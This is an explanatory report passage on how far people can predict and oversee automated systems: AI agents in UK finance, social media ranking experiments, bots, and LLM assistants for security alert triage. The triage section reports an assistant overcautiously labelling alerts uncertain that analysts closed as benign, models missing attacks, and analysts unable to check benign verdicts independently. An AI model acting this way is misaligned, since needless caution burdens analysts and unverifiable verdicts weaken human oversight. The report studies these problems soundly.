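The best evidence on use in Britain is the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey of 26 October 2026, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Of 196 firms, 86 per cent used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, and that the results describe only the firms that took part. The detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

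Business Quarter gives the shares of firms that had deployed agents with different degrees of independence. The firm counts in the table are approximate and based on the assumption that all 105 answered.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
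| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one firm can have several kinds of agent. Firms were most reluctant to let agents make high-impact decisions. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

This is evidence against the idea that AI agents already run the markets. It does not rule out problems in a particular market, because the survey counts firms rather than the money they trade. Two large firms with autonomous agents could matter more than fifty small ones without them. The survey's focus on agents may also miss learning programs that a firm regards as ordinary trading software. Hall cites a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money, which found that machine learning was common. The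 firms mostly used simple statistical methods to predict prices from the order book and recent trends, but most thought reinforcement learning was promising.

Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that, in the 2024 survey of 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it. That would be roughly 40 firms. The answer is hard to interpret, because a firm might be able to predict a model's usual output without being able to explain it, and firms may have different standards for what counts as "partial". Firms have since become more dependent on outside suppliers, which by 2026 provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 per cent of those they considered most important. A firm usually knows less about a supplier's model than about one it built.

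Some firms now doubt that they can realistically aim to understand a model's inner workings. The Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records participants' view that the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. These firms would benefit from lighter demands for explanation, but their view is reasonable for a model whose effects stay inside one firm. It is less reassuring for trading programs, because their effects also depend on competitors' programs, which the firm cannot test.

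## Can users predict what a social media feed will show?

A trading firm can read and test its own program, but a social media user can do neither and has to guess how the feed's program works from the posts it selected. The user can't see the posts it left out, which would be the most useful evidence. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the program on X, formerly Twitter, starts from about 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens the main feed. A user who reads 50 of them has seen about 3 per cent.

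Users also cannot see many of the reasons a post was selected. A post usually displays its likes, replies and time, but not the program's estimate of how close the reader is to the author. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) mentions signals such as how often two people interact, how many friends they share and whether they appear in the same photos.

### What users believed

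In 2013, many Facebook users did not know that their feeds left out some of their friends' posts. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) asked 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether a public story from an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their feeds. The interviews ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. Twenty-five of the 40 believed that Facebook showed them everything their friends posted. If they missed something, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

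The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had selected. Some discovered that friends they thought had gone quiet had been posting all along. One had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they weren't close.

People who knew about the filter had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than the others and did not have noticeably more friends. But they used the site more actively, visiting it 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the rest. All seven participants who managed a page or group, and so could see how many people each post reached, knew about the filter. The study can't show that active use taught them about it, because only 15 participants were aware and people who already suspected a filter may have been keener to adjust their settings. It does show that people can use a feed for years without knowing it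 is filtered.

In 2018, Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* reported that about 53 per cent of American users said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. Among users under 30, 59 per cent said they had a good understanding, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

Nobody checked whether the 59 per cent who were confident were right, and people can misjudge even how a ranking affects their own behaviour. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on a simulated Reddit feed. Posts received about 40 per cent less engagement when they ranked lower, yet participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices.

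Once users know that a program selects the posts they see, they develop folk theories about how it works. Eslami's group collected ten of these in *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016). One is that a post's likes and comments largely determine whether it appears, which *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) calls the Global Popularity Theory. The Eye of Providence theory is that Facebook sees everything its users do. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes how such theories spread through gossip and improve with trial and error, though they often remain inaccurate.

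People act on their theories about how a feed chooses posts. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook favoured commercial words. Other users blocked new mothers because they thought the women were posting too many baby pictures, but the pictures appeared so often because they were popular.

A false theory can still predict well. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes a 1986 study of how people think about thermostats. Some people think a thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting heats the house faster. They are wrong about how it works, but they correctly predict that turning it up will eventually make a cool room warmer. Researchers can use interviews to learn which theories people hold, but they need a test to find out how well those theories predict.

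### The three conditions

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, ran such a test. They claim that people can predict what an algorithm will do if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** its underlying concept comes readily to mind when people see what the algorithm does.
- **Compact:** the concept forms a single idea.
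- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the concept as the person would.

Suppose people try to predict how a program will sort photographs. If it separates crows from ravens, most people will not think of the distinction, so the concept is not available to them. If it picks out ten dog breeds that have nothing in common, even a dog expert will struggle to find the whole rule. If it separates cats from dogs but often mislabels them, people will find the right concept and still make wrong predictions. Several features can count as one idea if people already have a concept that unites them, as "engagement" unites likes, replies and views.

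None of the conditions limits how much a program calculates. Popowski and colleagues distinguish computational complexity, which is how hard the task is for the machine, from cognitive complexity, which is how hard the result is for a person to understand. To separate the two, they tested 25 ranking algorithms, including these six.

| Ranking rule | How the program applies it | Condition it fails |
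|---|---|---|
| Most likes first | Simple count | None |
| Most toxic first | Deep learning model | None |
| Best writing first | Large language model | None |
| Most commas, as a share of punctuation | Simple count | Available |
| Best or worst writing first, depending on the number of likes | Large language model and a rule | Compact |
| Most likes first, with some posts swapped at random | Simple count and noise | Aligned |

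Each of the 1,250 participants, all in the United States, was assigned one algorithm, with about 50 people per algorithm. They first spent at least a minute studying political posts from real Twitter feeds, starting with six that the algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low. They could ask for more posts, but nobody told them the ranking rule. They then saw pairs of new posts and chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher. They saw the right answers to ten practice questions but not to the 30 test questions, and earned a small bonus for each correct test answer beyond 15, the score expected from guessing.

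Participants predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time when it did not. They were right 79.6 per cent of the time about the least predictable of the five algorithms that met every condition, and 61.6 per cent of the time about the most predictable of the other 20. If the conditions made no difference, the chance of those five taking the top five places would be 1 in 53,130. Participants could predict the language model's ratings of writing quality but did little better than guessing when an algorithm counted commas.

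This is strong evidence that the conditions matter, but weaker evidence for the "only if" part of the claim. The researchers decided which conditions each algorithm met, and some of the algorithms that failed them were contrived, such as one that ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their like and view counts. In an earlier version of the study, when posts were ranked by likes divided by views, people predicted the ranking better than the theory allowed. Popowski and colleagues traced this to other features that happened to give similar rankings. They left the rule out of the final experiment, partly because they were unsure whether a combination of two features was compact. They had good reasons and disclosed the change, but it removed a borderline case, and commercial feeds may contain many such cases.

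The alignment condition is also nearly true by definition, because a person who has found the right concept and applies it as the program does will predict correctly. The result about which concepts people find is more informative.

### Right answers from wrong theories

Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm's rule closely or completely, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. Those who described the rule completely scored 97.5 per cent, so finding the rule was harder than applying it.

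People who did not find the rule tended to fall back on familiar ideas. When the algorithm ignored engagement, 44 per cent of participants still thought that it mattered, even though the instructions had said this was not the usual social media algorithm. When the algorithm ignored the time of posting, 19 per cent thought that it mattered. When practice questions contradicted a theory, some participants added features without saying how they combined. A theory like "views, retweets, date and whether it mentions Trump" is hard to disprove because it predicts very little.

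People with completely wrong theories scored 55 per cent on average. But about 8 per cent of participants, or roughly 100 people, scored at least 80 per cent (24 of 30 questions) with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. Someone who guesses has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of scoring that high, so luck would account for only about one of these people.

The rest probably benefited from correlations between features. Among the posts in the test, ranking by replies always gave the same answer as ranking by likes. Choosing the less toxic post gave the same answer as choosing the better-written one 85 per cent of the time. A participant could therefore match the average score for the predictable algorithms without thinking about writing quality. One participant scored 87 per cent by choosing the shorter post, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views.

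These theories work only while the correlation lasts. In a follow-up, the researchers chose posts without the helpful correlations, and accuracy fell. A wrong theory is an even worse guide to changing the outcome. Someone who believes that a feed penalises toxicity may be able to predict its ranking, but if the feed really ranks by the quality of the writing, removing the insults from a badly argued post may not raise it at all.

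### How commercial feeds differ

The experiment's task was in some ways easier than predicting a real feed. Each question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, so the contrast was always large. If X shows someone the top 50 of 1,700 candidates, every post they see comes from the top 3 per cent, and the differences between those posts may be slight. Participants also saw a sample of rejected posts and got practice questions with answers, which real users don't. But real users have years of experience and other people's theories to draw on, while the participants had a few minutes.

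Commercial feeds are also personalised, which the experiment did not test. Popowski and colleagues think personalisation might help users predict their feeds, because "it picks what I like" is a familiar idea that may match what the program does. This seems plausible for broad predictions, such as a football fan expecting football posts, but the fan will find it harder to predict which ones.

Combining many signals is a more serious problem. To score a post, X multiplies the estimated probability of each response, such as a like or a reply, by a weight and adds up the results. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of the code that the company published in 2023, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a reader has a 30 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 10 and 2 per cent. Counting a like as 1, the scores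 are

A: 0.30 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.57

B: 0.10 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.64

so B ranks higher. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If a like kept its old value, a reply would now be worth 10 likes. A would then score 0.40 and B 0.30, and their order would reverse although nothing about either post had changed.

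A user who says that X ranks by engagement is therefore right, but still can't put these two posts in order. The likes and replies shown on a post are other people's responses, while the formula depends on what this reader will probably do. Popowski and colleagues think that most confusion about commercial feeds arises because people readily think of engagement but don't know what combination of signals a platform means by it.

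Publishing the code has not made X's feed as predictable as the company suggested it would. In 2023, X said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version of the code and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released.

The rules also change, so a user's theory of the feed can go out of date. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a report that X began to rank posts in its Following feed by algorithm in November 2025, so anyone who still expected the newest posts first would have been wrong. PPC Land (2026) reported that in January 2026 X announced a system that relies on predictions of engagement instead of hand-engineered features.

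Platforms could give users better controls, but user satisfaction would be poor evidence that the controls work. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) describes an experiment in which people felt more satisfied with their news feed after receiving controls that did nothing.

### Predictable rankings and unpredictable platforms

The experiment still suggests that people can understand what a complex algorithm will do. People who want feeds they can understand often ask platforms to go back to showing the newest posts first. The five predictable rules included that one, but also two that relied on a large language model. A platform could therefore use a very complex program and still have a predictable feed, provided that the program ranks posts by something people recognise. Similarly, a large neural network isn't necessarily hard to predict. A trading program that learns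 its own strategy may be harder to predict because its strategy matches no concept that people already have.

Some users need to predict more than typical cases. Popowski and colleagues give the example of someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. This person needs to know exactly which posts the program classifies as harmful, not just that it hides harmful content. People often need to know more about a program's internal workings to anticipate its mistakes.

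A user who can predict a ranking perfectly may still be unable to predict what happens on the platform. Suppose a feed puts the posts with the most likes first. Anyone who knows how many likes two posts have can say which will rank higher. But Chan and Saha found that people engage more with posts near the top, so a post with a small early lead may collect more likes because of its position and stay there. To know this morning which post will be first tonight, a user would have to predict what thousands of other people and automated accounts will do, which the user's own feed doesn't show.

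## Can researchers measure what ranking, users and automated accounts do together?

Researchers can compare the feeds of thousands of people, which no single user can do. But ranking, users and posts keep changing one another, so it is hard to measure what each contributes.

Ranking programs, users and automated accounts influence one another in a loop. A program ranks posts, and users react to some of the posts they see. The platform records these reactions. Meanwhile, writers and the operators of automated accounts notice which posts did well and produce more like them. The platform then retrains the program on the recorded reactions and uses it to rank the new posts.

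Chan and Saha found that people react less to posts that rank lower, so the training data depend on the previous ranking. Suppose two posts are equally interesting, but out of 1,000 readers, 100 react to the one at the top and 60 to the one further down. Unless the program corrects for position, it will treat the first post as better and favour similar posts in future. It also has no data on how readers would have reacted to posts it never showed them.

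Because of this loop, researchers can't isolate the effect of a new ranking by comparing the platform before and after the change. The news differs between the two periods, users still follow accounts they found under the old ranking, and writers may take months to adapt to the new one.

An experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds solves part of the problem, because both groups live through the same news. But it can miss effects that arise only when everyone's feed changes. Suppose 40 per cent of the political posts people write are angry, and the ranking raises this to 50 per cent of the posts they see. If researchers give 1,000 volunteers a feed with the newest posts first, the share of angry posts those volunteers see will fall by 10 percentage points. If the platform did the same for all its users, angry posts would no longer reach a bigger audience, and perhaps only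 25 per cent of new posts would be angry. The full effect of the ranking would then be 25 points, but the experiment would detect only 10, because 1,000 volunteers among millions are too few for writers to notice and change what they post. The full effect could also be smaller than 10 points, for example if writers who lost readers tried to win them back with angrier posts.

### Test accounts and published code

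Researchers can study the ranking alone by replacing the users with test accounts. For example, two automated accounts might follow the same people, but one replies to angry posts and the other ignores them. The researchers record how the two feeds diverge. Tsvetkova and colleagues mention a version of this method that uses automated "drifters" to measure a platform's bias.

Comparisons that use scripted accounts are clean because a script does exactly what its author intends, but they don't show how many real people behave like the script. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that studies found viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links on other sites, although many people had suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. Researchers could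 not have discovered this with a test account that only clicks on recommendations.

Outsiders can also read some of X's ranking code, which the company first published in 2023. In April of that year, the code predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Readers could guess from this which posts would do well. If replies count heavily, for instance, posts that start arguments should rank high.

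But the code didn't show how often such posts would appear in people's feeds. The predictions come from models trained on users' behaviour, and Bekavac and Mayer found that even the 2025 release was incomplete. A list of engagement types also doesn't show how much news a feed will contain, because that depends on how users react to news. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) had to measure this from real feeds in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, posts from news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the newest-first feeds they collected but 11.3 per cent of the ranked ones.

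### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly moved some consenting users from the usual ranked feed to a newest-first feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and used data from more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

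Two related experiments changed Facebook feeds in other ways. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the main Facebook results shown in the table.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds; exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half | No significant change in polarisation |
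| No reshared posts | Friends' share of the feed fell by 10 percentage points; less political news | No significant change in polarisation |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | Exposure to those sources fell by about a third | No measurable change on eight measures |

The feeds changed a great deal, but attitudes did not. The researchers suggested that three months may have been too short, and that people are hard to persuade during a presidential campaign. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds. If Facebook's program put a post at the top of a friend's feed and the friend reshared it, it could appear in a participant's newest-first feed. The first experiment therefore measured the effect of changing one person's feed while most other people's stayed the same. It could not show whether Americans would be less polarised if Facebook had never ranked posts.

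The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed, which appears to favour ranking. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the ranked feed was not the usual one, because Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In separate data on more than a thousand news sources, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

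If the emergency changes lowered the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but only by roughly 22 per cent instead of 41. With the newest-first feed's untrustworthy share set at 100, the ranked feed's was about 59 and would have been about 78 without the changes.

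The changes could have affected only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which would make the correction smaller. But the 24 per cent comes from a before-and-after comparison across an election, and Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the same time. If it did, the changes had a larger effect than that figure. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sources.

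Any such measure also misses misleading content that nobody flagged. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raises this objection to a newer study, citing an estimate that misleading content about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the content they did flag.

The emergency changes didn't stay constant either. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson co-wrote. Some reduced a post's distribution according to how likely a program rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 70 per cent likely to break the rules lost 70 per cent of its distribution. Meta dropped these measures in early December, while the experiment was still running, and brought them back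 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

Meta replied that it had made the changes clear to researchers at the time, the ADM+S Centre reports. Meta had also described such measures publicly in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021). Holden Thorp, editor in chief of *Science*, which published the study, said no correction was warranted. But the journal ran an editorial to tell readers about the concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues stood by their results, and had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

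The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's normal ranking greatly reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, but that finding now applies to a period when the ranked feed was unusually restrained. Repeating the study under normal conditions will be hard because it depended on Meta's cooperation. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, thinks such a collaboration won't happen again. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their ranking. Laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act might help bring this about.

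### Anger and preference on Twitter

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed without displaying them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

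The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. In an earlier version of the paper, 62 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the newest-first feed. Participants also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

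Participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall than the newest-first ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The researchers then made a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. A platform that followed users' stated preferences could therefore make their feeds less hostile while also showing them less from people who disagree with them.

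These results are compatible with the Facebook experiment. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured attitudes over weeks and months. A tweet can make someone briefly angry at the other party without having a lasting effect on their views.

Their comparison feed doesn't show what Twitter would be like without ranking. The people who wrote its tweets had years to learn what the ranking rewards, so ranking may also have caused some of the anger in the 52 per cent of newest-first tweets. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges this and says the long-term effects may be larger than those it measured.

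Newer research on X also finds a gap between what people engage with and what they value. Stanford University (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who found that the feed uses engagement as a proxy for a person's interests and then shows them more of what they engaged with. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the feed served more "ragebait" to people who called themselves Democrats, but the reason is unclear. The feeds would look the same whether the algorithm treats Democrats differently or applies one rule to everyone and Democrats reply more often to posts that annoy them.

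### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Facebook experiment removed ranking from people who were already used to it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both adding and removing ranking on X, again without the company's cooperation. They paid their main sample of 4,965 active users in the United States to stay on either the ranked or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the study, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent the newest-first one.

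Switching from a newest-first feed to a ranked one moved political attitudes in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on attitudes. Neither switch significantly changed people's party loyalties or how they felt about the opposing party.

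Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help to explain this asymmetry. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and it showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the newest-first feed did. Some users started to follow these activists, so they would still see the activists' posts if they later turned ranking off. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the newest-first feeds of people the researchers had switched to ranking than in those of people who had never switched.

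If this explanation is correct, a platform that turned ranking on and later off would not return to its original state, so the lack of an effect in the Facebook experiment doesn't show that ranking had never influenced anyone. The explanation also fits experiments in which people left a platform and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In the 2020 election project, researchers had some of the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the study deactivate their accounts for six weeks. This lowered self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, though not by enough to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

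The evidence that ranking changed whom people follow is much weaker than the total sample size suggests. Among the 556 people who started on the newest-first feed and whose followed accounts the researchers could check, 11.7 per cent of those switched to ranking followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of the others, a difference of about ten people. People who had deliberately chosen the newest-first feed may also react differently from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality differences could explain part of the asymmetry. Like the Facebook researchers, they could not stop the platform from changing its ranking during the study, and X might have done so without their knowledge.

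Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the ranking themselves. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent study that used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down X's ranked feed. Moving these posts influenced how people felt about the opposing party, an effect that turning ranking off did not have.

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment with three feeds. One showed the newest posts first, another imitated the engagement ranking of platforms like X, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, as the researchers had designed it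 to do. The more useful finding is that people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Because the researchers wrote the rankings, they knew exactly what differed between the feeds, but they tested an imitation of commercial engagement rankings.

### Automated accounts

These experiments changed what people saw but did not change what automated accounts did. Bots also react to posts, and the ranking program may learn from their reactions. In the earlier example, the lower of two equally interesting posts had 60 reactions and the higher one had 100. If bots added 40 likes to the lower post, the program would rate the two posts equally. If the lower post then moved up, more real people would react to it, and the automated likes would become a shrinking share of its total. A researcher who looked at the totals later might conclude that bots had hardly mattered.

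Nobody knows exactly how many automated accounts there are. Tsvetkova and colleagues report estimates that 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter users were bots. They consider detection inherently limited, partly because the categories of account overlap. A person may run several fake accounts by hand, a program may control an account stolen from a real person, and some accounts are partly automated. Bot makers also adapt to detectors, so a method that once worked well may miss newer bots.

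Small error rates can account for the whole range of these estimates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 people. It flags 90 bots and 45 people, so the estimated share of bots is 13.5 per cent. A third of the flagged accounts belong to real users, who would lose their accounts if the platform deleted every flagged one. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of people, the estimate would be 9.9 per cent.

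Even an accurate count of bots would not show how much influence they have. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a study of a political event in which only 2 per cent of interactions were between two bots, 19 per cent were from bots to people and 76 per cent were between people. Bots therefore probably affect one another mostly through people and the ranking. People also add to the bots' influence. Another study in the review found that bots linked equally to true and false news from unreliable sites, but that people preferred the false stories, a preference that would have remained without the bots.

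Language models make detection harder, because one operator can give hundreds of accounts different personalities and writing styles. A detector based on repeated wording won't connect them. Checking for accounts that promote the same links at the same time might, but it would also pick up people in an organised campaign.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it is unclear whether the agents act on their own. An agent may write a post unprompted or because its owner told it what to say, or a person may post through the agent's account. If researchers treat all three kinds of post as agent behaviour, they will overestimate how much the agents do by themselves. To tell them apart, researchers would need the instructions each owner gave, which the posts don't show.

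## What can security analysts follow when attack and defence are automated?

A security team can see far more of its own network than an outside researcher can see of a social media platform. But the team has so many records that programs have to choose which ones a person looks at. Programs increasingly do the investigating too, and the attacker may also be a program.

Suppose a laptop on a university network contacts an outside address that has featured in earlier attacks. A sensor records the connection, and a detection rule raises an alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next at one university's security operations centre. The analyst looks up the reputation of the outside address, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, works out which device that was, and finds the device's owner. These systems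 aren't connected, so the analyst spends much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of the time deciding whether there has been a break-in.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose sensors record 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detection software catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, so it raises about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. If each alert takes five minutes to check, analysts need about 834 hours a day, or 104 eight-hour shifts, to check them all.

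The chance that any one alert is real is

db / [db + f(1 − b)],

where b is the share of events that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it comes to about 0.1 per cent. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 1999 and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. Perfect detection would add only a tenth of an attack per day to the true alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001 per cent would leave about 100 false alerts, which one analyst could almost check in a shift.

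The calculation treats every event separately, which makes the job look somewhat harder than it is. If the ten malicious events all belong to one break-in, the team needs to catch only one of them. If its misses were independent, a detector that caught half of malicious events would miss all ten only once in 1,024 break-ins. The team could then set a stricter threshold and get fewer false alarms. But misses often aren't independent, since an intruder with a stolen password may look like the real user at every step.

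### Alert fatigue

Analysts often say that nearly all their alerts are false. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022) and found that for most of these alerts, the rule had matched what it was supposed to match, but the activity was legitimate.

For example, fifteen of the alerts that Banstola and colleagues studied concerned a service that students can use to make their own computers reachable from outside the university. Such traffic is ordinary on a campus, though it might be alarming at a bank. An analyst who has worked at the university for a while knows this, but the detection rule doesn't account for it.

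*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) summarises interview research in which analysts complained that alerts were too numerous, uneven in quality and short on context. These conditions contribute to fatigue and poorer decisions. What counts as worth investigating also changes over time, and *REFINE* (2026) cites interviews that found managers and analysts disagreeing about how their security operations centres should work. Monotonous work also drives people to leave, and they take their local knowledge with them. Most of this evidence comes from analysts' own accounts of their work, so it supports the claim that fatigue is common more strongly than any estimate of how many attacks tired analysts miss.

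### AI assistants for triage

At first, analysts mainly used language models to help them read. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months, in which they asked for help interpreting technical records and wording reports but made the decisions themselves. Newer assistants also gather the evidence and propose a verdict.

In a simulated security centre, such an assistant cut the share of false alerts from 70 to 35 per cent and the time per investigation from three hours to one, according to *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025). This is an improvement only if the assistant doesn't also dismiss alerts about genuine attacks.

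*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of getting a language model to investigate security alerts. Models tended to miss attacks when they had not collected all the relevant evidence, and getting a model to review its own answer in the same conversation sometimes introduced new errors. The researchers then built a system in which the model must state a definite claim and review it in a separate context before a judge decides whether to close the alert. This cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4 to 3.1 per cent.

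The researchers tested their own system on public datasets, and its scores imply that about 95 per cent of the alerts it called attacks were attacks. That figure would be much lower in ordinary work, where attacks are rare. If half the test alerts were attacks, the system wrongly flagged about 5.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, given the 10,000 false alerts and 10 true ones from the earlier example, it would pass on about 540 false alerts, and 98 per cent of the alerts reaching analysts would still be harmless. But analysts could check them in fewer than six shifts instead of 104. The system would miss about one real attack every three days, compared with four a day for a system that missed 40.4 per cent.

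Banstola and colleagues tested an assistant on live alerts. Two doctoral students worked as analysts during a 14-month study and built the assistant, a program that gathered evidence and drafted the report. It could read the centre's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, but three of them handled 100 of those alerts.

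Analysts hardly used the assistant at first, trying it on only three alerts in more than four weeks. They didn't want to rely on a sentence saying that a reputation service had flagged an address, because a language model can make that up. The students then had the assistant attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The model could not produce images, so it could not have made up the screenshots, and analysts could check the evidence at a glance. Over the next nine weeks, analysts used the assistant on 105 alerts.

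Analysts reused at least some of the tool's text in 91 per cent of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent. The researchers estimate that the tool saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 per cent of the time per alert, compared with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

Most disagreements arose because the assistant was too cautious. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign, including the 15 about the students' computers. In seven cases, the assistant reported an attack and the analyst saw none. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement.

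The opposite mistake, calling an attack benign, would be much harder to notice. The study's figures imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts, and they may well have been right to. But if one of those verdicts was wrong, the analyst would have had little reason to look further, and nobody repeated the investigations independently. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who had read the assistant's reasoning could not independently judge its accuracy.

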